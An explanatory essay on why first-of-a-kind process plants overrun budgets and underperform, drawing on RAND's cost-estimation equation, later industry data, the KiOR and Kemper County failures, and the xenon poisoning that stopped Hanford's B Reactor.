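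Project definition is an index from 2 (best) to 8 (worst). It adds a score from 1 to 4 for how far the engineering has progressed to another for how well the team knows the actual site, including its soil and the environmental and safety requirements there. The full equation is:

estimated cost ÷ actual cost = 1.122 − 0.00297 × (percent of investment in new technology) − 0.0213 × (impurity rating) − 0.0114 × (number of steps) + 0.00111 × (percent of the three items included) − 0.0401 × (definition index)

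If the process is still in development, the last weight is 0.0636 instead of 0.0401. Poor definition therefore does about half as much damage again when the engineers are also unsure of the process. (The text of the study says that each step lowers the ratio by about one and a half points, but the fitted weight is 1.1 points.)

The imaginary solids plant with four new steps has seven steps in all. New technology accounts for half of its estimated cost, and its impurity rating is 3. The process is still in development. The engineers have done only a screening study, which scores 4 on the index, and have assumed the site conditions, which adds 3. Their estimate includes one of the three items. A standard plant also has seven steps and is at the same stage of planning, but its process is proven and has had no trouble with impurities.

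| | New solids plant | Standard plant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Investment in new technology (50% and 0%) | −0.15 | 0 |
| Impurity rating (3 and 0) | −0.06 | 0 |
| Number of steps (7 for both) | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Items included (33% for both) | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Definition index (7 for both) | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Estimated cost ÷ actual cost | 0.42 | 0.80 |

If the engineers estimate $100 million for each, the equation implies a final cost of about $237 million for the new plant and $125 million for the standard one.

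The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose both plants would make the same product, and the early estimates are $100 million for the new process and $150 million for the standard one. The new plant looks a third cheaper but would end up costing about $50 million more than the standard one. Merrow and colleagues warn that simple comparisons like this favour the technology people understand least.

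Waiting improves the ratio a good deal, from 0.42 to 0.75 if the new plant's process is out of development and its definition index has improved to 3. But the company has to pay for most of the engineering to get that far. A full design may cost a tenth or more as much as the whole plant, and the researchers observe that a company that pays for one has normally committed to building the plant.

The equation accounts for 83 percent of the variation in the ratio (an R-squared of 0.83), and it came within ten points of the actual ratio for 88 of the 106 estimates. As with the output equation, the researchers measured this fit on the same data they used to build it. The 106 estimates are also not all independent, because several often come from one plant and share its impurity rating and number of steps.

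The main result looks more reliable than the exact weights. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that unproven technology and poor definition would matter most, and an equation using only measures of those two and the impurity rating has an R-squared of 0.73. The three checklist items are harder to take literally. Merrow and colleagues suspect that the items stand for how thorough an estimate is overall, and admit that they may partly reflect bookkeeping, since some firms leave land out of the estimate and charge it to the project later.

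The share of investment in new technology predicted cost better than the number of new steps did, but the number of new steps predicted output better. This may be because an expensive new unit can upset the budget more than a cheap one, while either can stop the plant. Trouble handling solids was associated with very poor output but had almost no relationship with cost overruns. Coming in close to budget was therefore not a sign that a plant would run.

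### Why firms did not learn

The plants in the sample span about 12 years. Over that period, Merrow and colleagues found no improvement in the estimates and no change in how much companies expected their plants to produce. They suggest several possible explanations but say they have no single one.

Most plants a company builds are fairly standard, and ordinary estimating works fairly well for them. An estimating department could therefore have a good average record while being badly wrong about the few plants with new technology. It would have noticed this only by sorting its past projects by novelty, which many companies could not or did not do. Some had no central files, some kept extensive data of the wrong kind, and some had the right data but never paid anyone to analyse it.

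Christopher Myers, one of the three researchers, returned to the subject in a talk to chemical engineers. *Industry information practices and the failure to remember* (Myers, 1984) drew together several RAND studies. According to RAND, the work included an assessment of how 19 firms handled their information.

When a project went badly enough to prompt an inquiry, investigators identified the immediate cause, and those involved concluded that it wouldn't happen again. Merrow and colleagues think this confidence was justified only for very specific causes. If sludge blocks a pipe, for example, the company can fit a wider pipe in the next plant. But the next plant may contain some other material that nobody has handled at full scale. Investigators who study a single plant are likely to miss this broader problem, because it becomes obvious only when someone compares many plants.

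In the 1970s, it was also easy for estimators to blame the wrong causes for their errors. Inflation had reached levels the industry had never seen, energy prices had jumped, and the rules kept changing. All of these raised costs, so they were plausible explanations, but they accounted for little of the error.

Researchers already knew the general pattern. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) had found the same main sources of error in cost estimates for weapons, public works and energy plants: how well people had defined the system, how much it changed afterwards and how innovative it was. RAND researchers had been studying the effect of technical novelty on the cost of weapons since 1959. In the first phase of the plant research, the team found that cost estimates had risen sharply for all ten energy projects it examined, and that three of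 the four that had been built ran poorly.

Managers made some estimates worse by rejecting them as too high and sending them back. The estimators usually responded by cutting the contingency, which is the allowance for unforeseen costs, and by replacing cautious assumptions with optimistic ones, though they had learned nothing new about the plant. The reduced estimates were routinely further from the actual cost than the originals, which had usually been too low already. Merrow and colleagues left these reduced estimates out of the analysis, so companies' estimating was somewhat worse in practice than the averages above suggest.

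Kubic gives a much older example of estimates falling before work began. In 1879 an engineering congress in Paris estimated that a canal across Panama would cost $214 million. By the following March the estimate had fallen to $120 million. The French company then spent $235 million and finished about 40 percent of the job.

Some companies did allow for the problem. Chemical and oil companies would commonly build a plant with unproven technology only if they expected an after-tax return of 25 to 40 percent, which left room for higher costs and lower output. In other companies, senior managers mentally raised the estimates. Merrow and colleagues point out that such methods correct for the average error but not for how much the error varies between projects, so companies using them may reject a sound project and still approve a terrible one.

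A few companies seemed to estimate costs better. They had rules for how well a team must define a project before asking management for money. These companies faced the same inflation and regulators as everyone else, which is some evidence that other firms could have learned to estimate better too.

### Megaprojects and gas-to-liquids plants

Builders continued to underestimate costs after the 1970s. Kubic summarises a study in which Merrow and others examined 47 projects that each cost more than about $800 million in 2013 dollars. On average, the final cost was 1.88 times the estimate at the start of detailed design, and 1.67 times for the 16 process plants. The study linked first-of-a-kind technology to average cost growth of 42 percent.

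Regulation was the strongest predictor of overruns in the 47 projects, which seems to contradict the 1981 result. Much of the difference probably comes from what the studies counted. The 1981 figures exclude the cost of rules introduced after an estimate was made, and they cover only process plants. The 47 projects include six nuclear reactors, the type of project that had the most trouble with regulators.

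Kubic's own examples are plants that turn natural gas into liquid fuels such as diesel. They aren't strictly pioneer plants, because companies had used the technology before and the new plants contained few significant innovations. But only a handful existed, so the owners, designers and contractors probably had little experience of building them.

| Plant | First estimate | Latest figure | Ratio |
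|---|---|---|---|
| Oryx, Qatar | $0.85 billion (2003) | $1.2 billion (2006) | 1.4 |
| Escravos, Nigeria | $1.7 billion (2005) | $10 billion (2014) | 5.9 |
| Pearl, Qatar | $5 billion (2007) | $19 billion (2011) | 3.8 |
| Palm, Qatar (cancelled) | $7 billion (2006) | $18 billion (2007) | 2.6 |
| Westlake, Louisiana (cancelled) | $12.5 billion (2013) | $20 billion (2013) | 1.6 |

These ratios include inflation and the other factors that Merrow and colleagues removed from theirs, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. But inflation can't explain the larger ratios, because the plant cost index Kubic uses rose only about 8 percent between 2007 and 2014. He doesn't count Westlake as real growth, because its first figure was probably a rough estimate with a margin of error of up to 100 percent.

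Relying on an earlier plant can lead builders to misjudge the cost of a new one, as Escravos shows. It was designed for the same output as Oryx, and both used technology from the South African company Sasol. Kubic thinks the first estimate for Escravos was based on experience with Oryx, adjusted for inflation and location. But Oryx stood in an industrial city, as part of a larger gas-processing complex, and needed fewer supporting facilities of its own. Escravos needed more of them, in a country where building cost roughly twice as much and delays were widespread. Oryx was also still unfinished when the first Escravos figure appeared in April 2005.

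The planners of Palm and Pearl had a similar problem. Both plants were to be more than four times the size of any existing plant, so the planners had to extrapolate from two working plants and a third nearing completion.

Kubic says he is speculating about the causes, since the owners never published detailed costs. He argues that the first estimates were at fault rather than the construction. Once he corrects for inflation and location, all the plants except Oryx fall within 30 percent of a single curve relating cost to size, and he thinks construction mistakes would have scattered them more widely. This evidence is a bit weaker than it sounds because four of the nine plants in his comparison had not been built, so their figures are themselves estimates, and because his correction for location uses factors from 1980.

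### Later data on new technology

The largest later dataset is Merrow's collection of innovative projects at Independent Project Analysis (IPA). About 650 of them had at least one new step, and the rest, roughly as many, only combined proven steps in a new way. Merrow measures overruns from the estimate on which the company authorised the project, so his percentages are smaller than overruns measured from rough early estimates.

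On average, each new step adds 3.1 percent to the overrun, and each new combination of proven steps adds 2.7 percent. Even technology that other companies already use adds 8 percent when it is new to the company building the plant.

Companies increase the contingency by only 0.3 percent for each new step. A project with three new steps can expect an additional overrun of about 9 percent but has only about 1 percent of extra contingency to cover it. The contingency is 8 to 9 percent of the estimate for most projects, and only 11 percent when the process is substantially or entirely new. Companies also allow too little for poor project definition. Each point of worse preparation on the firm's own index adds 2.6 percent to the overrun but less than 0.3 percent to the contingency.

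Poor project definition also continues to increase overruns more in plants with more new steps. A one-point improvement in preparation reduces the overrun by about 3 percent for a standard plant, 6 percent for a plant with four new steps and 9 percent for one with five.

These figures come from IPA, which sells project advice, so they need the same caution as the firm's output data. Its article on plants that produced too little in their first year, *Closing the Operational Performance Gap*, ends by inviting readers to discuss their own projects with the firm. The article attributes poor early production more often to business decisions, such as overestimating demand, than to technical faults.

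Still, the results from the different periods are consistent. Someone who knew how much of a plant was new, and how little of it the engineers had worked out, could have made a fair guess at the size of the overrun, though not at which piece of equipment would cause it. The people in charge usually had this information but approved a budget that did not reflect it.

Merrow believes that project teams and estimators know about the risk, but that setting the contingency is extremely political in most companies. He gives no separate evidence of what the teams believed, so this is one experienced observer's judgement. It fits with the earlier study, in which managers sent estimates back to be reduced.

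Companies have also lost some of their knowledge. Merrow writes that, outside pharmaceuticals, projects with new technology had become unusual by 2000, and that companies lost many of the people and facilities needed for them. Oil refiners innovate least often, usually when a regulation forces them to, and their overruns grow by 11 percent with each new step. Chemical companies have kept more of their expertise and see smaller increases. In recent recycling and renewable-energy projects, Merrow finds that teams underestimate how much of their technology is new, as some teams did 30 years earlier.

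## KiOR and Kemper County: two plants that failed at full scale

Plants that handled solids averaged 49 percent of design capacity in the RAND sample. Two later first-of-a-kind plants in Mississippi did much worse. KiOR, a Texas start-up, built one in Columbus to turn wood chips into motor fuel. A subsidiary of the utility Southern Company built the other in Kemper County to turn lignite (a soft, wet brown coal) into gas, burn the gas for electricity and capture most of the carbon dioxide. Both companies had tested their process at smaller scale. Court and regulatory filings describe in unusual detail what went wrong at full scale and how much of it people inside the companies expected.

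### How KiOR turned wood into fuel

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas outlines KiOR's process in *Berry et al v. Cannon et al* (2016), a ruling on a lawsuit by the company's investors. Machinery reduced the wood to a dry dust as fine as flour. In a reactor, a catalyst broke up and vaporised the wood's molecules, producing crude oil along with water, light gases and coke, a solid residue. A separator removed the catalyst and sent it to a regenerator, which cleaned it for reuse. A recovery unit collected the oil, and a hydrotreater used hydrogen to turn it into gasoline and diesel.

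Refineries have used most of these machines on petroleum for decades, but the reactor, separator and regenerator were KiOR's own technology, and nobody had run them commercially on wood. Wood oil also contains a lot of oxygen. According to Biofuels Digest's *KiOR and the Iceberg We Failed to See* (2026), KiOR's oil was about 17 percent oxygen, and the company's oil-industry partners couldn't process it. KiOR spent another $90 million on a hydrotreater and a hydrogen plant.

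The largest earlier trial was a demonstration unit near Houston that handled roughly 10 dry tons of wood a day. The Columbus plant was designed to handle 500, about fifty times as much.

### What Columbus produced

KiOR said in a May 2013 filing, quoted in Biofuels Digest's *KiOR* (2016), that its plant was designed to produce up to 13 million gallons of fuel a year. At the start of 2013, its managers forecast 3 to 5 million gallons for the year. The plant produced 894,000, about 7 percent of the design figure.

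That design figure was ambitious from the start. KiOR had told investors it could get 67 gallons of fuel from a dry ton of wood. At that yield, a plant that took in 500 tons every day of the year would make 12.2 million gallons. AltEnergyStocks' *KiOR* describes how staff could do a similar calculation for an earlier announcement of more than 11 million gallons and find that it required 73 gallons a ton, even if the plant ran an optimistic 85 percent of the time.

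In mid-2013, according to the investors' complaint, a staff engineer told KiOR's former senior scientist that Columbus was getting at most 22 gallons a ton, about a third of the promised yield. At that rate, 894,000 gallons would have taken about 41,000 tons of wood, or 22 percent of what the plant should have processed in a year. On these figures, the trouble with keeping the plant running and supplied with wood reduced output even more than the low yield did, although accounts of KiOR mostly blame the catalyst.

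Former employees described conveyors that could not deliver enough wood, undersized equipment, tar building up where the plant separated its products, and a vapour-recovery unit that needed a redesign. These descriptions come from the plaintiffs, and the District Court had to assume they were true at that stage. But the company's chief executive, Fred Cannon, eventually gave a similar account, telling investors in January 2014 that "structural design bottlenecks and reliability issues" were limiting how much wood the plant could take. KiOR closed the plant for good that March and filed for bankruptcy in November.

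### What the Houston unit had shown

The SEC (2016), the US regulator of financial markets, sued KiOR and Cannon over the 67-gallon figure. It objected that KiOR said it had "achieved" 67 gallons when the number depended on technology still under development. The SEC did not dispute that the process worked, since both a laboratory pilot and the Houston unit had made crude oil from wood.

KiOR had used an off-the-shelf catalyst for the Houston runs but planned to use its own at Columbus. In some tests at the time, its own catalyst gave lower yields. The company also assumed that the new catalyst would wear out slowly, with a replacement rate of 0.83 percent, though the rate in Houston was 7 percent according to some internal documents. Third, it assumed that the plant would recover nearly all the oil that normally escapes with the water and gas. Some estimates put that loss at 10 to 30 percent,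 and KiOR went bankrupt before it finished developing a way to prevent it. Without these assumptions, typical yields were 44 to 55 gallons, according to certain internal documents.

The Houston unit had therefore already shown a good part of the problem. If it typically produced about 50 gallons a ton and Columbus produced 22, then somewhat more than a third of the gap between the promised and actual yields was visible in the smaller unit, and the rest appeared at full scale. This split is rough, because the senior scientist put the Houston yield at only 40 gallons, which would raise the share visible beforehand to more than half.

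If the complaint is accurate, employees disagreed with management about this for years. The senior scientist said he told Vinod Khosla, KiOR's co-founder and majority shareholder, in 2010 that the technology was not yet meeting expectations. He also knew of data that put the production cost at $6 to $7 a gallon, while the company was telling investors it could get below $1.80 at a larger plant. The other co-founder, Paul O'Connor, reviewed the data in late 2011 and found hardly any progress since 2009. In the spring of 2012, as the company finished the plant, its research director told the board to expect 30 to 40 gallons.

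By O'Connor's account, Cannon replied that O'Connor was being too pessimistic. Through most of 2013 KiOR told investors that Columbus had ordinary start-up problems. O'Connor believed this too until an audit that November, and he did not conclude until January 2014 that the main faults could already have been seen in Houston. Even O'Connor, the best-informed critic, had expected low yields but had not foreseen how badly the plant as a whole would run.

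The executives argued that the law protected their forecasts and that the plaintiffs had not shown falsehood or intent. The judge dismissed the claims against Khosla and the finance chief, and ruled out liability for the statements about the Houston unit. She let the case against Cannon proceed over his statements about how the Columbus plant was running. Mississippi had meanwhile sued Cannon, Khosla and others for fraud, alleging that they misrepresented the technology to get a state loan, as Magnolia Tribune's *Lawsuit alleges fraud by KiOR executives, investors* (2015) reports.

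### From lignite to electricity at Kemper

Kemper's process had more steps than Columbus's. The table draws on *The Proposed Action and Alternatives*, part of the Department of Energy's 2009 environmental review, and *Kemper County Energy Facility* (2017), from the department's National Energy Technology Laboratory. Syngas is the fuel gas the plant made from lignite.

| Stage | What it did | What was new |
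|---|---|---|
| Drying and milling | Dried lignite that was about 45 percent water and ground it to powder | The largest coal dryers of their type |
| Feeding | Forced the powder into a vessel at about 40 times atmospheric pressure | Southern's own design |
| Gasifier | Mixed the powder with air and circulating hot ash to make syngas | First commercial use at this scale |
| Ash removal | Cooled the ash and brought it down to normal pressure | Southern's own design |
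| Syngas cooler | Used the heat of the gas to make steam for a turbine | First superheated steam from this source at such a plant |
| Filter | Took fine ash out of the gas | Three times the size of any earlier one |
| Gas clean-up | Removed ammonia, sulphur, carbon dioxide and mercury | Known processes, partly on a new type of gas |
| Power generation | Burned the gas in two turbines and used the waste heat to run a third on steam | Standard equipment |

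To capture the carbon, the plant first reacted carbon monoxide in the syngas with steam to make carbon dioxide and hydrogen (CO + H₂O → CO₂ + H₂). A solvent then absorbed the carbon dioxide, and a pipeline took it to oilfields, where companies would pump it underground to push out more oil.

The stages depended on each other. Power Magazine's *Kemper County IGCC Project Update*, an article by three of the project's managers, explains that the gas turbines ran on gas from the gasifiers, while the turbines' compressors supplied about 40 percent of the gasifiers' air. (IGCC stands for integrated gasification combined cycle.) When demand rises, an ordinary gas-fired station can draw more fuel from the pipeline, but Kemper's operators also had to adjust the coal and air going into the gasifier.

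Southern, the engineering firm KBR and the Energy Department had developed the gasifier at Wilsonville, Alabama. The pilot ran for more than 15,600 hours, including 2,300 on lignite from another Mississippi mine. It took in roughly two tons of coal an hour, while each of Kemper's two gasifiers was designed for about 290, a scale-up of well over a hundred times. The builders aimed to have the gasifiers available at least 80 percent of the time without a spare unit.

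### Kemper's year on lignite

The Kemper plant was due to open in May 2014. Operators first fed coal to a gasifier in July 2016, and Southern suspended work on the gasifiers on 28 June 2017.

NETL's figure of 224 days of gasifier operation at Kemper adds together the days for two gasifiers. *IM Monthly Report* (2017), by URS, the engineering firm that monitored the project for Mississippi's utility regulator, gives 93 days of syngas production for one and 128 for the other. The whole plant, with both gasifiers feeding both turbines, generated electricity for only 138 hours, and never for more than 54 hours at a time. The turbines produced 164,900 megawatt-hours from syngas, about 4 percent of what they could have produced at full load between July 2016 and the shutdown.

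Several parts of the Kemper plant did work. The gasifiers reached their full design rate for coal, the plant captured the intended 65 percent of the carbon dioxide, and its acid and ammonia were good enough to sell. NETL gives the gasifiers' availability as over 90 percent once coal feeding began, but syngas production was available at most 38 percent of the time, a figure NETL considers typical for a gasification plant's first year. Most likely, the gasifiers were usually able to run while some other part of the chain was not.

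Lunsford's (2017) presentation of Southern's results, *Kemper County IGCC*, lists the faults that remained. The last column of the table is an inference from his descriptions.

| Fault | Could the Wilsonville pilot have shown it? |
|---|---|
| Lignite often too wet or the wrong size for the dryers | Partly, if it had used the same mine's lignite and the same type of dryer |
| Heat-resistant lining broke off inside the gasifier and blocked the ash outlet | No, the workshop had installed it badly |
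| Tubes in the syngas coolers leaked at their supports | Probably not, as the full-size tubes were too thin for the stress |
| Scrubbers sent too much water to the water-treatment system | No, the system was overwhelmed when both gasifiers ran at high rates |
| Salts formed in the ammonia equipment | Perhaps, if it had included the same water treatment |

The reaction that turns lignite into gas, which the pilot had tested for thousands of hours, also worked in a gasifier more than a hundred times larger. The plant failed to run steadily because of faults in lignite handling, workmanship, metal tubes and a water system. Southern regarded much of this equipment as commercially available. This fits Merrow's later finding that teams underestimate the risk of combining proven steps in a new way. Better engineering could have caught at least one of the faults without a pilot, because a stress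 calculation made after the leaks showed that the cooler tubes were too thin.

Southern maintained that it could have fixed all this. It had modified the coal dryers in May and June 2017 so that two could do the work of three, and it had scheduled repairs to the lining and scrubbers for October. One gasifier was running well when operators took it off line. But *Kemper County IGCC Faces Redesign Challenges* (Wagman, 2017) reports that three weeks before the shutdown, the utility said major systems needed a redesign for sustained operation. It is unknown whether the repairs would have been enough, because the plant had developed new faults every few months and may well have had others that had not yet appeared.

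### What Kemper cost and why it stopped

Kemper's original budget was $2.4 billion, according to CEI's *Southern Company Power Plant Investigation Misses Larger Policy Scandal*, a commentary from a free-market think tank. Mississippi's regulator allowed the company to charge customers for up to $2.88 billion. By late 2017, the costs subject to that cap had reached $5.9 billion, about two and a half times the budget. The company had spent another $1.6 billion on items outside the cap, such as the lignite mine, the carbon dioxide pipeline and interest, for a total of $7.5 billion.

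Merrow and colleagues had found that early estimates for poorly defined projects were much too low, and Kemper was poorly defined when construction began. Only 10 to 20 percent of the design was complete by then, according to the *New York Times* reporter Ian Urbina, who is quoted in Physics Today's *The New York Times and other media question clean coal's prospects*.

Some employees realised early that the schedule was impossible. A 2019 court order in a shareholders' lawsuit, *Monroe County Employees' Retirement System v. The Southern Company*, cites an internal email from April 2012 that described the project as late and over budget. That June an engineer, Brett Wingo, warned that a change of materials would cause a 40-week delay. Executives kept telling investors that Kemper was on schedule. They also said that the gasifier was in place by September 2012, though the first one did not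 arrive until January 2013.

Outsiders could see some of this too. In 2012, the *Kemper IGCC Project Cost and Schedule Risk Report* from IEEFA, a research group critical of coal, used the company's own monthly reports to argue that the plant was 40 to 45 percent complete, while the company said it was 70 percent complete.

Southern called Wingo's concerns "unsubstantiated and not otherwise supported by the facts." SEC staff closed an investigation in November 2017 without recommending action. The plaintiffs' law firm, Robbins Geller, reports in *Monroe County Employees’ Retirement System v. The Southern Company* that Southern later settled the lawsuit for $87.5 million. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on who knew what.

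These disputes are mostly about the schedule and the budget. Unlike at KiOR, there is little sign that insiders doubted the central process would work, and it did work.

Southern blamed the shutdown mainly on the price of natural gas. According to NETL, the long-term price forecast had fallen by more than 70 percent since the project's approval in 2010. This is a serious defence, because Kemper's turbines could also burn natural gas, and by 2017 it was so cheap that making gas from lignite would have been hard to justify even in a plant that worked. But Southern had already spent the $7.5 billion, so it was comparing the price of natural gas only with the cost of running and repairing the lignite equipment. That cost would have been lower at a reliable plant, which would have strengthened the case for continuing to use lignite.

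In December 2017 the company agreed to a settlement under which customers would pay nothing for the gasifiers and the plant would burn only natural gas. Southern demolished part of the plant in October 2021, according to IEEFA.

### Would the RAND predictors have flagged them?

The RAND performance equation needs four facts about a plant, and the only certain one here is that both plants handled solids. The number of new steps depends on how finely one divides the process. KiOR had two on a lenient count (cracking wood and hydrotreating the wood oil) and four on a stricter count that adds feeding wood dust and recovering oil from water. Kemper had four (coal feeding, the gasifier, ash removal and the syngas cooler), or six if the dryers and filter count as new because of their unprecedented size. The figures for heat and mass balances and for waste are guesses.

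| | KiOR, lenient | KiOR, strict | Kemper, lenient | Kemper, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New steps | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Balances known from earlier plants | 30% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Waste-handling difficulty | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicted performance | 54% | 24% | 34% | 4% |

The low predictions don't depend much on these guesses, which hindsight may have biased toward the known outcomes. Even if designers could have taken half of the balances from earlier plants and waste had caused no trouble, the lenient counts would give only 65 percent for KiOR and 46 percent for Kemper. An owner who knew the 1981 study had good reason to expect far less than the usual 85 to 95 percent.

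The equation still overpredicted KiOR's performance. The plant's actual 7 percent is 17 points below the strict prediction and 47 below the lenient one, a bigger miss than for any of the 43 plants used to build the equation. Kemper has no comparable figure because it never got through start-up. RAND's sample probably left out plants like these two.

### Commercial pressure and the small trial

Each company spent years on a small trial, a step that companies in a hurry often skip. Commercial pressure affected what each concluded from its trial and how quickly it moved to full scale.

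KiOR needed a yield figure that would attract investors. It went public in June 2011 based on the Houston results and raised $150 million, and its Columbus plant was mechanically complete by April 2012. According to the SEC, Cannon received stock bonuses based partly on completing the share offering. By the time O'Connor presented his reviews, the company had publicly promised 67 gallons and was already building the plant. An operations superintendent later said that the plant "was hastily put together and they were trying to make it run."

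Biofuels Digest reports that a group inside KiOR had designed a two-reactor process to deal with the catalyst's rapid loss of activity, and that others argued for slowing down to establish what the existing process could do. The company did neither. A start-up with no product to sell can't test indefinitely. If KiOR had promised 45 gallons in its prospectus, it might not have raised the money for any plant, but investors would have been judging the process it actually had.

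Fortune (2016) attributes Mississippi's series of failed clean-technology factories to a governor who was eager to attract such projects and a state development agency that lacked the skills to vet them.

At Kemper, Southern was under pressure to meet a deadline. It stood to lose $133 million in tax credits if the plant did not open by May 2014. It would also have to return a partner's $150 million deposit with interest, and its contract to sell the carbon dioxide depended on finishing on time. NRDC, an environmental group, adds that Southern hoped to sell the gasifier technology more widely. The Energy Department, which helped pay for both the pilot and the plant, was proud of the pace. NETL (2017) lists among the pilot's accomplishments that the technology went from construction of the test site to selection for a commercial plant in eight years, "in record time."

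A single gasifier with its own clean-up equipment and turbine would have been a cheaper first plant. It could have revealed every fault on Lunsford's list except the overloading of the water system by two gasifiers at once. But it would have delayed the full plant by years, and Southern would have missed the tax-credit deadline.

The gasifier lining began to flake while workers were drying it, before the plant had handled any lignite. Wingo said he learned of lining failures in February 2012, but Lunsford writes that the construction schedule prevented a replacement. Workers later had to replace the bottom sections inside the finished gasifier. The upper section kept shedding pieces into the ash outlet. Southern planned to replace it in October 2017 but gave up on the gasifiers about three months before then.

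## The Hanford B Reactor: a first plant rescued by spare capacity

KiOR and Southern failed at full scale despite years of small trials. DuPont had less to work from when it built the B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to develop an atomic bomb. The B Reactor was the first full-scale reactor for making plutonium. Within a day of starting, it stopped by itself because of an effect nobody had measured. DuPont could restart it because its engineers had left room for more fuel than the physicists thought it would need, and the plant reached full power within five months of start-up.

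The core was a 1,200-ton block of graphite with 2,004 aluminium tubes through it, according to a fact sheet from the Department of Energy (2020). Workers loaded the tubes with uranium slugs sealed in aluminium, and pumps drove river water around the slugs to cool them. The reactor was designed to run at 250 megawatts, while the most powerful earlier reactor, X-10 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had reached about 4 megawatts.

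### How a chain reaction keeps going

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a slow neutron, it usually splits and releases two or three new neutrons. The reaction continues if, on average, at least one of these splits another nucleus. Graphite helps by slowing the neutrons down, which makes uranium-235 more likely to absorb them. But many neutrons escape from the core or end up in the aluminium, the water or the far more common uranium-238. (The last of these is the point of the plant, since uranium-238 that absorbs a neutron turns into plutonium within days.)

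Physicists use the letter k for the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is 1, the power stays level. If k is 0.99, 1,000 neutrons become 990 in the next generation and about 366 after a hundred generations. A generation lasts a small fraction of a second, so a reactor with k even slightly below 1 doesn't run for long. Operators adjust k by moving control rods that contain boron, which absorbs neutrons. Any other absorber in the core also lowers k, but operators can't withdraw it. Engineers call such an absorber a poison.

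The designers had very little k to spare. In *Dale Babcock's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 1986), Babcock, a chemist who directed a group of physicists and engineers at DuPont, recalled that a reactor of this type began with a surplus of about 2 percent. The losses from the water, the aluminium and everything else the engineers added had to stay within that surplus.

Splitting uranium also leaves behind many kinds of smaller nuclei, called fission products, and nobody had measured how strongly most of them absorbed neutrons. Physicists express this as a cross-section, the size of the target that a nucleus presents to a neutron, measured in barns. The largest known cross-section was about 50,000 barns. John Wheeler, a physicist on loan to DuPont from the Chicago laboratory, calculated that fission products would be a serious problem only if one of them had a cross-section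 above about 150,000 barns.

### The reactor stops

Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, put the first slug into the B Reactor on 13 September 1944. After two weeks of loading and measuring, 901 tubes held fuel. The operators began running the reactor late on 26 September. They held it at 200 kilowatts, then raised it to 9 megawatts, a record but less than 4 percent of the design power.

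Then k began to fall. Roger Rohrbacher, a Hanford veteran, describes in the museum's *The Control Room* how the operators kept pulling the rods out as the power dropped, until all the rods were out and the power was zero. That was on the evening of 27 September. By the next day the reactor could run again, but when the operators raised the power, it dropped once more.

(Accounts differ about the hours. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a reprint of an Energy Department history, has the reactor running without incident until about 3 a.m. on the 27th. The operating records put the rise to 9 megawatts at 1:40 that afternoon and the start of the decline about six hours later.)

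An Army captain at the site listed six possible causes in his diary. For example, air might have replaced the helium around the graphite, or a neutron-absorbing solution might have leaked from the safety equipment. Cooling water might have seeped into the graphite, and some people thought it had then drained out, which would explain the recovery. The staff tested these ideas and ruled them out.

Wheeler had been worrying about poisons for two years, and he said later that the reactor's recovery gave him the clue. A permanent absorber would have kept the reactor off, but this one was disappearing within hours, so it was probably radioactive and decaying into something harmless. It had also been slow to appear, which suggested that fission first produced a harmless parent nucleus that then decayed into the poison. Both had to have half-lives of several hours, a half-life being the time in which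 half of a radioactive substance decays. In *More detailed account of the Hanford problems*, Wheeler says that when he looked at the chart of known nuclei, only iodine-135 as the parent and xenon-135 as the poison fitted.

Babcock remembered a slightly less tidy process, in which Wheeler picked three pairs of nuclei that might fit and three small teams calculated how k would have changed with each. Babcock's team happened to have iodine and xenon but was slow, so the other teams finished first and came over to help. When he plotted the readings, they fell on the curve his team had calculated.

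Iodine-135 has a half-life of about 6.6 hours, and xenon-135 has one of about 9.1 hours. Almost all the xenon comes from the decay of iodine-135, and at steady power the amount of xenon takes 40 to 50 hours to level off, according to the Department of Energy's *Xenon-135 Response to Reactor Power Changes* (1993). The two half-lives give roughly the following build-up in a reactor at low power, ignoring the small amounts of xenon that fission makes directly and that neutrons destroy.

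| Hours at steady power | Xenon, as percent of its final level |
|---|---|
| 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 29 |
| 24 | 63 |
| 48 | 92 |

A reactor can therefore run normally for hours before xenon stops it. The Hanford physicists put the cross-section of xenon-135 at about 3.5 million barns, 70 times the previous record.

The diagnosis was fast, though perhaps not as fast as the participants remembered. Wheeler said it took him a day. Crawford Greenewalt, DuPont's technical director for the project, said he plotted the readings on the first night, saw a straight line, concluded that it was radioactive decay, and woke up to find the problem solved. (He remembered using log-log paper but probably meant semi-log, on which decay makes a straight line.) The captain's diary first mentions a poison descended from a fission product on 30 September and names xenon-135 on 3 October, so even by its dates the diagnosis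 took less than a week. Also on 3 October, Walter Zinn, at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, reported the same effect in a small reactor of a different type.

### Why the smaller reactors had not revealed it

Fermi's first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, could not have shown the effect. It had no shielding or cooling, and Snell and Weinberg write in *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge Graphite Reactor* that its operators could safely run it at no more than one or two kilowatts, and only briefly. Xenon takes hours to build up, and almost none would have formed at such low power.

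X-10 ran for ten months before the B Reactor started, and people often describe it as Hanford's pilot plant. That description annoyed Roger Williams, one of the DuPont managers in charge, who wanted the official history to record that his company had designed the Hanford reactors without much guidance from X-10. The dates support him, since DuPont settled the basic designs of both on the same day in February 1943, with air cooling for X-10 and water cooling for Hanford. When X-10 started up that November, crews were already building the B Reactor. X-10 mainly supplied small amounts of plutonium for testing the chemical separation process, and future Hanford operators trained there. Of the 32 tasks assigned to its staff in January 1944, only three concerned the design of the Hanford reactors.

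X-10 did produce enough xenon to measure. Snell and Weinberg, who both worked at Oak Ridge, calculate that at 500 kilowatts the xenon lowered k by about a fortieth of a percent. To compensate, the operators would have had to move the rods 15 inches over 20 hours. But k also fell as the reactor warmed up, so they were used to pulling the rods out after reaching power and saw nothing odd in it. Once they knew about xenon, they went back and saw its effect very clearly. By mid-1944 X-10 was running at several times 500 kilowatts, so the effect should have been several times larger.

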